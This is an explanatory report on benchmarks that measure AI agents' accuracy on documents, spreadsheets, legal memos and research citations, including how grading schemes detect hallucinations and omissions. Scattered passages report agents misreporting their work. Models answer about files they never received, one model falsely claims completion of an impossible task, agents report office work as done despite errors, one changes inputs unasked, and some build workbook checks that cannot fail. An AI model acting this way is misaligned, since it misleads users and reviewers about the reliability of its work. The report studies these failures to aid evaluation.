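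| What the model received | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the correct statement | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| The correct statement and similar ones from other years | 85.0% | 87.5% |
| Results of a search across all statements | 37.1% | 30.4% |

The last row covers only the questions that the models answered. Most of the drop there occurred because the search selected the wrong record. The middle row is more surprising, because the correct statement was always present. Seekr traced which source influenced each answer and found that the models sometimes relied on a similar statement from another year.

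In the middle row, Llama's correct answers fell from 76 to 68 and Qwen's from 74 to 70. With numbers this small, a change of four questions could be due to chance. But the direction fits earlier studies, cited in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026), in which irrelevant passages caused large drops in accuracy, especially when the passages were closely related to the question.

Both of Seekr's models are older and open-weight, so the rates may not apply to current frontier models. OfficeQA Pro provides the closest evidence on newer ones. The Treasury often revises its figures, so the same statistic can have different values in different bulletins. For example, the December 2013 issue revised figures for March, May and June that had appeared in September. Agents often stopped at the first plausible value, even when the instructions told them to use the most recently published one.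 When forced to check for revisions, they searched repeatedly, filled their working memory with text, lost track of results they had already confirmed and used approximations instead.

This differs from Seekr's middle condition because an agent that stops early may never see the revised figure. A tester can separate the two problems by asking each failed question again and giving the model only the correct record. If the model now answers correctly, the cause was probably the search or the similar records. If it still fails, it has trouble reading or using the record.

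### Answers about files the model never received

A model can also describe a file that it never received. An upload may fail, a scanned PDF may have no extractable text, or a link may lead to a login page. If the software does not report the problem, the model receives only the user's request and perhaps a filename. It can still write a typical summary of a quarterly report, because predicting text does not require a source. Such an answer implies that the model read the file, which is false even if some of the details are right.

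OpenAI removed images from prompts and then asked models questions about the missing images. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an essay credited to Claude, reports that o3 answered confidently 86.7% of the time and the later GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. At those rates, if ten of every 1,000 uploads failed silently, o3 would invent about nine answers and GPT-5 about one. Both models are now old, so the figures are mainly useful as evidence that developers can greatly reduce this behaviour.

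More recent results on related behaviour are less encouraging. According to Hetzscholdt, an outside test found that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible coding task in 29% of samples. Databricks also asked the OfficeQA Pro questions without supplying documents or tools. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each got less than 3% exactly right, yet they declined only 10–15% of the questions. Many of the wrong answers were plausible, since 17–24% of all answers fell within 5% of the correct value. This test differs somewhat from a missing attachment, because the models had no reason to expect a file, but it shows that newer models still give precise figures without a source.

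A partly read file is probably harder to detect than a missing one. If software cuts a lease off after page 30, the model has real text to quote and no obvious sign that a schedule is missing. It may report that the lease contains no guarantee. A firm can test its system for both problems by asking the same questions with the file removed, with a blank file and with the last pages cut off. The model should report what it could not read. Any answer that depends on the missing pages is an error, even if it is correct.

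## Working with spreadsheets

Parts of a workbook are hard to read because much of its meaning may lie outside its cell values. A formula on one tab may depend on a lookup table on another. Shading may mark a record as no longer valid, a comment may qualify a figure, and a pasted picture may show details that aren't in any cell. Regular users know which tab is out of date and which total the finance team trusts, but they seldom record this in the file.

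Agents usually open workbooks with code, often by loading each tab as a plain table of rows and columns. As Garre and colleagues point out in their paper on GDP.xlsx, this keeps the values but drops formats, comments and drawings. Their test files include most of the following cases:

| Where the meaning is | Example | What a plain table keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Another tab | Tenants' rights to end their leases early | Nothing, unless the agent loads that tab too |
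| A formula | A summary total that omits a row | The total, but not the range it adds up |
| A comment | A rent concession | Nothing |
| A filter | A tenancy hidden from view | The row, with no sign that it was hidden |
| Strikethrough or colour | A record that needs different treatment | The value without the mark |
| A pasted image | A diagram that labels a cabinet | Nothing |

Losing a filter can reveal a tenancy that belongs in the answer, but it can also bring back rows that someone filtered out for a good reason.

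### Questions about a whole workbook

GDP.xlsx has 70 requests from professionals in 13 fields, each with a complete file. The files are 58 Excel workbooks and 12 CSV files (tables stored as plain text), with 2.18 million filled cells in total. The median file has about 3,600 filled cells, the largest has more than 300,000, and one workbook has 60 tabs. The requests are short, and 58 do not contain the word "tab" or "sheet". In 41 tasks the agent has to combine information from several tabs, and in 21 the answer depends on layout or formatting. Another common trap, in 14 tasks, is a request that contains a wrong figure or asks for something that is not in the file.

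The rubrics contain 791 criteria, about 11 per task. The judge is an agent that can open the workbook and run code, so unlike the GDP.pdf judge, it can check a disputed figure. It grades only the written answer, not any files created by the model being tested.

Surge AI tested 20 model configurations in September 2026, with five attempts per task and up to an hour for each. The median all-criteria pass rate was 19.3%. Surge AI's leaderboard still had the same 20 entries in mid-November, including these:

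| Model | All-criteria pass rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 23.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 22.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 22.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0% |

Because there are only 70 tasks, Argon's score has a 95% margin of error of up to about 11 points, which makes its lead over Opus 5.5 less certain than it looks. Its 28-point lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro is much too large to be due to chance. The scores also leave out attempts that ended in a time-out or a technical error, which raises the score of any model that tends to run out of time on hard files. However, the pass rates are probably lower than on ordinary requests, because the contributors started from work that AI models had already failed to do for them.

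### Precision and recall

The GDP.xlsx request about tenancies, mentioned earlier, asks for a table in which nine tenancies belong. Muse Spark 1.3 listed the six whose rent discounts are ending and missed the three on another tab. Two measures describe this result:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{correct items listed}}{\text{all items listed}}=\frac{6}{6}=100\%$$

$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{correct items listed}}{\text{all items that belong}}=\frac{6}{9}=67\%$$

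Recall or precision is easy to maximise alone. If the workbook had 40 tenancies, a list of all 40 would have a recall of 100% but a precision of 9/40, or 23%. The harmonic mean that VeriScore uses would give Muse Spark's list 80%, even though it omits a third of the tenancies it should include. GDP.xlsx is stricter. In 39 of the 70 tasks, the rubric requires every member of a set and forbids any other item, so an attempt passes only if both measures are 100%.

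GPT-6 Astra had a similar problem with the medical form described earlier. It listed three of the form's eight codes for housebound patients and no incorrect ones, so its precision was 100% but its recall was 38%.

Low recall is harder for a reviewer to catch, because checking all six rows of the rent table against the workbook would reveal no errors. An incomplete list also turns an omission into a hallucination when later figures are based on it. If each of the nine tenants paid $10,000 a month, the rent affected would be $90,000, but a total based on the list would be $60,000.

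### False statements of absence and wrong substitutes

In a certification tracker in GDP.xlsx, two products look equally ready on the main status sheet. Each has a pending certification, which is acceptable only if a particular party is handling it. GPT-6 Astra recommended both products and said the workbook did not identify who handles a pending certification. Another tab gives this information and shows that only one product is cleared.

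The answer contains two hallucinations, and the statement about the workbook led to the recommendation. That statement also looks like a careful disclosure of a gap, so a manager might accept it more readily than an unexplained recommendation. A reviewer should check a claim that "the file does not say" something, just as they would check a figure.

An agent using Gemini 3.8 Flash was asked for the location and number of an auxiliary power cabinet in an equipment register. The cabinet appears only in a diagram pasted onto a sheet, and the agent instead gave the number of another cabinet, which it found in a list of signals. Checking that the number exists in the workbook would not catch this error.

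Garre and colleagues describe only four failed attempts in detail, so these cases show what can go wrong but not how often. In all four, the file contained the evidence the agent missed, and the agent had the tools to find it.

### Right once or right every time

An agent may answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next, because each run samples new text. AA-AnalystAgent measures this variation by having each model attempt every question five times. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (2026) introduced the test in August with 80 questions about real spreadsheets and documents, such as government spending reports, weather data and financial models. A numerical comparison and a model judge mark each answer right or wrong.

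Let $p_i$ be a model's chance of answering question $i$ correctly on one attempt, and let $n$ be the number of questions. If the attempts are independent, the expected scores are

$$\text{average success}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i$$

$$\text{success on all five}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i^5$$

$$\text{success at least once}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left(1-(1-p_i)^5\right)$$

Two models with the same average can differ enormously on the other measures:

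| Hypothetical model | Average success | At least once in five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right on 60% of questions, always wrong on the rest | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 60% likely to be right on every question | 60% | 99% | 8% |

At launch, Claude Opus 5 led with 54% of questions right on all five attempts, followed by GPT-5.5 with 50% and Claude Fable 5 with 49%. GPT-5.5 had the highest average success rate at 66%, while Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both averaged 64%. Gemini was right on all five attempts for only 41% of questions and right at least once for 81%. This means that, of the 80 questions, it answered 33 correctly every time, 32 only some of the time, and 15 never. Its average implies that about 57% of its attempts at those 32 questions were correct.

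The leaders have changed since then. In early December, Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark* had a different leader for each measure:

| Measure | Leading model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All five attempts | GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 62.5% |
| Average success | Inkling 2 Small | 71.3% |
| At least once in five | Inkling 2 Mini | 91.3% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's average is at most 70.5%, since three other entries lead that ranking with 70.5% or more. It always answers 50 of the 80 questions correctly, so it can be right in at most about a fifth of its attempts at the other 30. Most of its errors are therefore stable, meaning that a second run would often be wrong too. The scores do not show whether the two wrong answers would match.

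Artificial Analysis argues that success on all five attempts matters most because an analyst's agent is useful only if nobody has to recheck its answers. This is a good reason to use that measure when choosing a model for routine unsupervised work. Average success is more relevant to someone who will run the agent once and check the result anyway. Success on at least one attempt is useful only to someone who can tell which of the five answers is right.

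Artificial Analysis also classified 1,567 failed attempts by ten leading models. In 57% of them, the agent chose a wrong source or interpretation early and kept to it. One set of example questions uses California's Medicaid spending reports, which put the children's health insurance programme in a separate workbook. An agent that opened the wrong workbook could do every later calculation correctly and still get the total wrong.

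The models failed in different ways. Grok 4.5 misread specialist terms in 23% of its failures (median 38%), but relied on its own assumptions instead of the evidence in the documents in 54% (median 43%). Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview made both errors less often than the median but made more errors in modelling, scaling and adding up, which appeared in 51% of its failures. A failure can fall into more than one category, so the percentages do not sum to 100%.

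### What can go wrong inside a new workbook

Operating spreadsheet software is no longer the main obstacle for agents. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) reports that three models scored 98% on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. Most of the lost points came from misreading the page, and the models usually reported the work as done anyway.

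Building a workbook that others can rely on is harder. A written answer needs to be right once, but a workbook also has to stay right when someone changes an assumption. Suppose an agent builds a rent schedule for the lease in the earlier example, at $10,000 a month for a year and 3% more in the second year. The user later changes the starting rent to $11,000. These are the two-year totals if the agent makes one of four common errors:

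| What the agent did | Total at $10,000 | Total at $11,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Built the schedule correctly | $243,600 | $267,960 |
| Typed the total in as a number | $243,600 | $243,600 |
| Used a range that stops a month early | $233,300 | $256,630 |
| Linked the increase to an empty cell | $240,000 | $264,000 |
| Changed the increase to 3.5% without being asked | $244,200 | $268,620 |

The typed-in total is correct on delivery and becomes wrong only when someone changes the rent, so a test that compares numbers in the delivered file would pass it. The unrequested change is also hard to notice, because all the formulas are sound and the total is off by only 0.2%.

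### Comparing every cell

*SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) grades most of its tasks by comparing the agent's file with an expert's. Experts built complete workbooks from financial reports and company filings, then removed parts or planted errors for the agent to fix. On average, each of the 321 tasks involves 12 tabs and requires changes to 594 cells.

The test's modification score is the average share of cells needing a change that end up with the right value. Accuracy is the share of tasks in which every cell in the file is correct, including those the agent should have left alone, so one unrequested change to a value fails the task. For chart tasks, a model judge applies a rubric instead. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall accuracy, at 34.9%.

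| Type of task | Cells changed correctly by Opus 4.6 | Tasks with every cell right |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in a template | 92.0% | 52.6% |
| Financial modelling | 89.7% | 34.0% |
| Finding and fixing errors | 50.4% | 12.0% |

The gap between the two columns is partly due to the number of cells in each task. A financial modelling task requires changes to about 1,165 cells. If an agent got each one right 99.9% of the time independently, only 31% of its files would be perfect. Opus 4.6 got far fewer cells right, but 34% of its files were perfect, so its errors must be concentrated in some of the files. The published scores do not show how many files failed only because the agent changed cells it should have left alone. A firm running its own test could count those files separately by comparing these cells before and after the task.

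In the debugging tasks, the agent has to find and fix errors without being told where they are or what kind to look for. Opus 4.6 corrected 87% of the affected cells when the planted error was a wrong sign, but only 40% when it was a number typed into a formula. Its worst result was 18%, for formulas that displayed an error message such as #REF!, which means the formula refers to a cell that no longer exists. These errors are the easiest to see, but they are hard to fix because the cause often lies on another tab and the agent has to work out what the formula originally referred to.

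In one financial modelling task, an agent running Opus 4.6 had to fill in six groups of cells in a bank's workbook. It wrote textbook formulas, such as total equity divided by shares outstanding for book value per share, but did not check how the workbook was laid out, so its cell references did not match the rows. Only 4.1% of the cells were right. The failure resembles the drilling example in GDP.pdf.

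An automated analysis of Opus 4.6's failures had a similar result. The model failed mainly because it inspected the workbook too little and changed the wrong cells. All the models tested date from early 2026 or before, so current models would probably score higher. Comparing values would still miss some totals that were typed in instead of calculated with formulas.

### Grading the formulas as well as the numbers

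*MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026) used a model judge to grade complete workbooks on accuracy, formulas and format. The tasks come mainly from financial modelling competitions and a training course. In one, the agent receives a PDF about a fictional company and has to build its projected accounts and calculate the return on buying it over ten years.

The judge caught two errors that a comparison of final numbers would have missed. In a trading simulation of more than 1,000 rows, an agent from Claude's website did the calculations elsewhere and pasted in the results, which were correct but would not update if the inputs changed. In another workbook, the same agent summed four quarters of profit using a range that was off by one, but the quarterly figures were so close to each other that the final answers were still right.

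Yen and colleagues tested the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, by planting errors in correct workbooks. It caught all five typed-in values and all six wrong ranges, but missed both errors in absolute references, which keep a formula pointing at the same cell when someone copies it. On real attempts, its verdicts matched 92% of 408 expert labels. Agents built on Claude Fable 5 scored highest, with those built on GPT-5.6 Sol close behind. Scores fell sharply on harder tasks.

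Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) wrote 101 new tasks for *MBABench-2.0*. Each task gives the agent inputs and instructions but no finished model. They estimate that the longest would take an experienced modeller 33 hours. Every agent also receives a set of house rules. The rubric has 129 criteria, and 105 to 126 of them apply to any one task. Software checks 20 of the 129, including whether the final answers are correct, and a judge based on GPT-5.6 Sol grades the rest.

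A workbook passes if all its final answers are right and it breaks no more than eight of the other criteria, with a lower limit for the most important ones. This tolerance compensates for the judge's mistakes. On 12 attempts that experts also graded, the judge wrongly flagged 1.8% of the criteria that a workbook met, which is about two false flags in a perfect workbook with 109 judged criteria. The tolerance raises such a workbook's chance of passing from about 14% to about 95%. The judge also missed 11% of real violations, so some flawed workbooks will pass, and Poeltl and colleagues treat the pass rate as an upper bound.

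The best agent, GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex, passed only 16% of the tasks. A workbook can fail on clarity or flexibility alone, so the 84% that failed did not necessarily all contain false numbers. On accuracy alone, the best agent got every final answer right in 59% of tasks of medium difficulty or above and 45% of the hardest tasks.

### Why the numbers were wrong

Poeltl and colleagues also examined every attempt with a wrong final answer and identified its main cause:

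| Cause | Share of wrong attempts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading the instructions | 44% | Paying a full monthly salary twice a month |
| Poor professional judgment | 28% | Comparing a profit that includes other income with a budget that excludes it |
| Delivery or technical failure | 15% | Leaving every answer cell blank |
| Building the model incorrectly | 11% | Including 45 quarterly loan payments instead of 46 |
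| No check for plausibility | 2% | Letting the share of customers using a product grow past 100% |

Misreading and poor judgment accounted for 85% of wrong attempts by the Claude and GPT agents, compared with 52% for the Gemini, Grok, Kimi and Qwen agents. The stronger agents made far fewer mistakes in building and delivering the file, but no fewer mistakes of reading or judgment. Software can find a blank cell or a broken formula, but a reviewer has to understand the request to notice that a well-built spreadsheet was built for a different one.

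In one task, an agent must produce a company's daily accounts for 3,653 days, a valuation and answers to 130 questions. Calendar shortcuts produce plausible errors. For example, a cost of $100 a day comes to $3,100 in January and $2,800 in February, but an agent that divides the annual total by twelve will report $3,041.67 for both. On one question, seven agents gave the balance of shareholders' capital ($933.6 million) instead of the requested cash movement ($26.4 million). Both figures belong in the financial model, so a reader who looked up the reported one would find it there.

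Only Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Cowork answered all 130 questions correctly, but its workbook still failed. Claude had hardcoded the dates and the ten-year period, and the spreadsheet model broke when someone substantially changed key inputs.

### When the workbook's own checks are wrong

Many agents add checks to their workbooks, but a check can give false reassurance. In one task, GPT-6 Astra set each forecast to the average of the past five years and then tested whether it lay between the lowest and highest values from those years. The check could never fail, because an average always lies within the range of the values used to calculate it.

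In another workbook, Grok 4.6 added an overall flag, a cell that displays "OK" unless some other check displays "FAIL". Its formula counted only the word "FAIL", not error messages such as #VALUE!, so a broken check counted as a pass. Poeltl and colleagues found this kind of hallucination, an overall flag that stayed at "OK" despite broken checks, in dozens of workbooks from several agents. A reviewer can test a flag by entering a deliberately wrong value and seeing whether the flag changes.

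### Finch, BlueFin and partial credit

*Finch* (2025) uses workbooks from real offices, drawing on 15,000 spreadsheets and 500,000 emails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and on files from other financial institutions. A single assignment may combine data entry, a web search, calculations and a report. Experts and an automated process grade the results. Under human grading, GPT-5.1 Pro passed 38.4% of the assignments overall, with 44.3% for those with one or two tasks and 23.5% for longer ones. Irregular layouts and business rules buried in formulas caused trouble, as they do in the other tests. The models date from late 2025, so the drop on longer assignments is more informative now than the pass rates.

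BlueFin (2026), by Kundurthy, Na and colleagues, covers building, editing and querying finance workbooks. According to Garre and colleagues, a judge agent grades the building and editing tasks against expert-validated criteria. Poeltl and colleagues, however, group BlueFin with tests of question answering and small edits, so it probably measures how well an agent builds a large spreadsheet model from scratch less reliably than MBABench-2.0 does.

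Similar work can receive very different scores under different grading rules. In a financial modelling test by the evaluation company Vals AI, the best model, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 76.7%. In half of the test, the agent fills in a template and has to match each cell exactly. In the other half, it builds a workbook from scratch and receives partial credit for correct numbers, formulas and presentation.

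MBABench-2.0 also reports a partial-credit score. Fable 5.1, running in Anthropic's Claude Code at maximum effort, averaged 90.1 out of 100, although no agent passed more than 16% of the tasks. An agent that returned the input workbook unchanged would score about 50, because the file already meets many of the criteria on structure and format.

### How often people make spreadsheet errors

People make many spreadsheet errors too. Poeltl and colleagues recall that an unclear spreadsheet led Barclays to buy 179 more assets than it intended from the failed bank Lehman Brothers in 2008. Raymond Panko, who has studied spreadsheet errors since the 1990s, concluded in *What We Know About Spreadsheet Errors* that even carefully developed spreadsheets have errors in 1% or more of their formula cells. At a 1% error rate, a workbook with 500 formulas would have about five wrong ones, and if the errors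 were independent, the chance of having none would be less than 1%.

Comparing Panko's 1% with the modification scores in *SpreadsheetBench 2*, where Opus 4.6 got about 10% of the cells wrong in financial modelling, would be unfair to the model. If one wrong formula feeds 50 others, the benchmark counts 51 wrong cells, whereas an auditor looking for the source of the problem would count one error. The workbooks also differ, since Panko's figure covers spreadsheets in general and the benchmark uses large files with hundreds of missing or damaged cells.

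Comparing people's error rate of 1% per formula with agents' all-criteria pass rates would be unfair to the agents. If a test failed any workbook with a single wrong formula, people with that error rate would also fail nearly every large task. A pass rate of 16% or 38% therefore does not show that agents are worse than professionals.

None of these tests provides a proper human score. MBABench-2.0 reports no human baseline. For SpreadsheetBench 2, two experts independently solved each task to find faults in it, and the team revised the tasks until the solutions agreed. This shows that the tasks can be solved, but it doesn't measure how often a professional would get them right at the first attempt. To measure that, a firm would have to give its staff and an agent the same files and instructions, then have someone grade both sets of workbooks without knowing who made them. Recording the time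 taken would also be useful, because agents finish the MBABench-2.0 tasks far faster than the estimated human times, and some of the time saved could go into checking.

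## Producing complete reports and legal memos

Unlike most questions about a workbook, a legal memo has no single right answer, because two good lawyers with the same files would write different memos. A memo may also contain hundreds of claims drawn from dozens of documents, so graders have to look for both false statements and missing points. They can use a rubric to find missing points, check the memo against the source files to find unsupported claims, and compare two documents side by side to see which one a professional would rather use. The main tests combine these methods differently, and a model can lead one test while ranking low on another.

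### How Harvey LAB-AA grades a document

The legal AI company Harvey released its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) in May 2026. The first version has more than 1,200 tasks and 75,000 expert-written criteria, according to LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026). *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) explains that each task consists of an instruction, a client's files and a document to produce for review. In one public example, the agent receives contracts from a company that is for sale. It must find the clauses that a change of owner would trigger and write a report for the deal team.

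Artificial Analysis runs its own version, Harvey LAB-AA, on 120 tasks that Harvey keeps private, five in each of 24 practice areas. The agent works without internet access and has up to 200 turns to write memos, deposition summaries, marked-up contracts and similar documents. The rubrics have 44 to 90 criteria each, with a median of 55.

The original version had a single judge and no check for hallucinations, as Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) describes. Harvey's studies then found that hallucinations strongly affected which of two otherwise thorough documents legal experts preferred. Version 1.1 therefore adds a check against the source files. According to Artificial Analysis, grading now works as follows:

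1. Three model judges (GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5) each pass or fail every criterion. They see the instructions and the agent's document but not the source files.
2. A "lister" judge looks for false assertions in the document and quotes evidence for each one.
3. A "skeptic" judge re-examines each flag against the same files. It upholds the flag, dismisses it or merges it with another, and decides whether the error is material or minor.
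4. If the skeptic upholds even one material hallucination, the task scores zero. Otherwise, the score is the share of the three rubric judges that passed every criterion.

For $N$ tasks, the overall score is

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\,\frac{k_i}{3}$$

where $k_i$ is the number of judges that passed every criterion in task $i$, and $g_i$ is 0 if the document contains a material hallucination and 1 if it does not. A memo that satisfies two of the three judges earns two-thirds of a point, but only if it has no material hallucination.

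The check covers statements that contradict a source, content attributed to a source that lacks it, and specific claims about the matter that have no basis in the files. It does not cover legal correctness or citations to cases and statutes, so a memo that relies on an invented court decision could pass. The skeptic also errs on the side of dismissing flags, so the published counts probably leave out some real errors.

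### Complete but not accurate

These are some of the results that Artificial Analysis had published by early December 2026:

| Model and reasoning effort | Score | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2, maximum | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 |
| Muse Wonder Full, maximum | 13.1% | 95.5% | 0.62 |
| Grok 4.7, extra-high | 9.4% | 92.8% | 0.74 |
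| Qwen4 Max | 9.4% | 91.2% | 0.36 |
| Muse Spark 1.3, maximum | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 |

Among the top 15 entries, Muse Spark 1.3 met the most criteria and also had the most material hallucinations. It averaged 1.68 per task, which amounts to about 200 over 120 tasks, compared with 90 for Fable 5.2 and seven for GPT-6.2 Astra. A document can cover what the rubric requires and still contain false claims. For example, it can meet a criterion by mentioning a guarantee but invent the guarantor's address elsewhere. Writing more may also help a model meet more criteria while giving it more chances to make an error. If each of Muse Spark's documents contained 300 claims, about one claim in 180 would be materially false.

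The average number of hallucinations per task doesn't show how many documents contain one, because one document may contain several. At least 94% of GPT-6.2 Astra's documents must have none, since an average of 0.06 per task means that at most 6% of tasks can have any. The same reasoning gives a minimum of only 25% for Fable 5.2. If hallucinations were spread randomly across tasks, about 47% of Fable 5.2's documents and 19% of Muse Spark's would have none.

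OpenAI's models have a large lead on this measure. All eight of their entries in the top 15 have rates of 0.09 or less, while no other company's entry is below 0.36. However, the hallucination check uses GPT-6 Sol, another OpenAI model, which could overlook mistakes that related models tend to make. Artificial Analysis tested the three rubric judges for bias towards their own model families and found little, but the hallucination check has no panel of judges from different companies. The gap is probably too wide for bias to explain all of it. Repeating the check with another company's model would show how much the choice of checker affects the results.

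The leader also seems to have had the advantage of a built-in legal search index, whereas the standard agents could use only the supplied files.

### Why the top score is only 20.8%

Missed criteria, rather than hallucinations, account for nearly all of Astra for Law's low score. Its hallucination rate of 0.03 means three or four material hallucinations in 120 tasks, so removing them all would raise the score by about three points at most.

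Astra for Law meets 94.4% of criteria, so it misses about three on a rubric of 55. If the misses were independent, it would meet all 55 criteria on about 4% of tasks ($0.944^{55}$), and a model would need to meet 98.7% of criteria to pass half of the tasks. Astra for Law's actual pass rate is higher than 4% because its misses are concentrated in some of the tasks.

Judge errors also add up over such long rubrics. At the 1.8% rate of false flags in MBABench-2.0, a single judge would pass a flawless memo on all 55 criteria only about 37% of the time if the errors were independent. Adding more judges does not solve this, because each judge must still pass the memo on every criterion. Artificial Analysis also publishes a score that allows one or two missed criteria and is less sensitive to a single mistake.

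With a score of 20.8%, about 79% of the documents fell short, but many of these probably lacked only a few points, which a lawyer could add quickly if she knew what they were.

The top score comes from one attempt at each of 120 tasks and has a margin of error of up to seven points, so the order of the leading models is uncertain. Progress has been fast. On October 10, 2026, DoNews' *Grok 4.7 在 Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 上排名第一* reported that Grok 4.7 ranked first. Its score is now 9.4%, less than half of the top score. Claude Fable 5's July score of 14.2% is not comparable because it comes from the original version of LAB-AA. Vals AI also runs LAB, using Harvey's own harness and grading method, and its results are not comparable with either version of LAB-AA.

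### Projects with thousands of files

AA-Briefcase tests longer projects in which the relevant facts may be scattered across emails, chat messages, spreadsheets and meeting transcripts, whereas a legal task starts with the client's files in one place. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes four simulated projects that each last several weeks, with 91 tasks in total. The nearly 2,000 source files include more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages, some of which contradict each other. Agents must produce documents such as financial models and board presentations.

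At launch in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 met more criteria than any other model, but it met every criterion in only 3% of tasks, or about three of the 91. In 31 tasks, no model met more than half of the criteria.

Weaker models failed most often by missing relevant files, submitting unusable documents or submitting nothing. Missed requirements, either in the task or in the source files, made up a larger share of stronger models' failures, though this does not mean that stronger models missed more requirements overall. Wrong or unfinished analysis was common at every level. This pattern suggests that reviewers will find the remaining errors harder to notice, because a polished presentation that ignores a condition in an email is less obviously wrong than a missing presentation.

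Tasks were also harder when they required more files. The strongest group of models met about 55% of the criteria that required only the instructions and about 40% of those that required at least five files.

AA-Briefcase measures hallucination less directly than LAB-AA does. Its rubric judges don't receive the source files, and Artificial Analysis tells them to assess only whether a citation is present, specific and well-formed. A false figure with a specific, well-formed citation can therefore pass. The final score also depends on two comparisons between models' documents, one on analysis and one on presentation.

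The final score is an Elo rating, a scale that comes from chess and turns the results of many comparisons into one number for each model. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* had these leaders in early December:

| Model at maximum effort | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1811 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1796 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1781 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 1729 |
| Qwen4 Max | 1685 |

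On the usual Elo scale, Sonnet 5.5's 30-point lead over Fable 5.2 means it would win about 54% of comparisons between the two. Fable 5.2 is third on AA-Briefcase but 13th on LAB-AA. OpenAI has no model in the AA-Briefcase top 15, although it holds the first two places on LAB-AA. The tasks differ, and so does the grading, because AA-Briefcase rewards presentation and has no separate check for hallucinations. At launch, the two models with the best presentation scores inspected images of their work 21 and 12 times per task. This helps them find a chart that runs off the page, but it won't reveal a wrong number in the chart.

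The agents in AA-Briefcase also start each task afresh, and in later weeks they may receive standard versions of earlier work instead of their own. This makes the comparison fairer, but unlike in a real project, an agent's mistake in week one cannot spoil its report in week four.

### What preference grading can miss

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared models' work with that of human professionals. The OpenAI team collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations and graded a published set of 220. An expert in the occupation read the request and its reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled documents. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, matched or beat the professional's work in 47.6% of comparisons.

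Experts can judge qualities that are hard to put in a rubric, such as clarity and tone, but the document they prefer isn't always the most accurate. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy, including following instructions and calculating correctly. Formatting was the most common reason experts rejected GPT-5's work. All the models sometimes invented data or miscalculated.

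Graders also have limited time. Experts took an average of 109 minutes to grade a task the first time, while a professional took 404 minutes to do the work itself. A grader can probably check the main figures in that time but not trace every claim to its source. Experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time. Rankings are also relative, so a report with three false statements can win if the other report has five, or if the grader misses all three.

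Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts how serious the failures were when GPT-5 lost to a human. About 3% of the losing documents had catastrophic failures, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud, and about 26% were otherwise unfit for use. In 23% of cases, the second expert thought GPT-5's work was better, and most of the rest were acceptable but weaker than the human version. The experts did not rate how serious the errors were in GPT-5's winning documents, so the results do not show how many of those contained a serious error that the first grader missed.

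Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their cost estimates leave out the harm from catastrophic mistakes. A task costs $361 on average when a professional does it. If an expert instead reviews one attempt by GPT-5 and redoes the task if the attempt is not good enough, the average cost falls to about $306. But if one document in 100 contained a serious error that the expert missed, an average loss of more than $5,500 per error would outweigh the saving of $55 per task.

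Artificial Analysis runs the same 220 GDPval tasks with three model judges in place of the experts. The judges receive the reference files, so they could notice an unsupported claim, but like the experts, they only choose the better of two documents. A GDPval ranking therefore does not give a hallucination rate, whether experts or models do the judging.

### Citations in research reports

A research agent searches the web and writes a report with links to its sources. The links make the report easier to check, but a cited page may not exist, may be about something else, or may cover the right subject without supporting the claim.

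*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested whether the links cited by 14 models worked, led to relevant pages, and supported the models' claims. The models consistently linked to working, relevant pages, but every company's models did worst on factual support. When agents searched more, factual support got worse while the other two measures stayed about the same. A reader who clicks a link and sees a relevant page has therefore learned little about whether the claim is right.

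Some addresses are invented, however. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3–13% of the web addresses that models and research agents cited were fabricated. It also summarises two earlier tests of whether citations support their claims:

| Test | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DRBench | 100 research tasks at PhD level | Citation accuracy from 78% (OpenAI Deep Research) to 94% (Claude with search) |
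| DRACO | 100 tasks based on real use of Perplexity | Best system scored 65% on citation quality and 68% on factual accuracy |

The two tests use different tasks and grading methods, so the gap between their scores does not mean that research agents got worse. Even at 94% accuracy, the best DRBench result, a report with 50 citations would have three that do not support their claims, and at 78% it would have 11.

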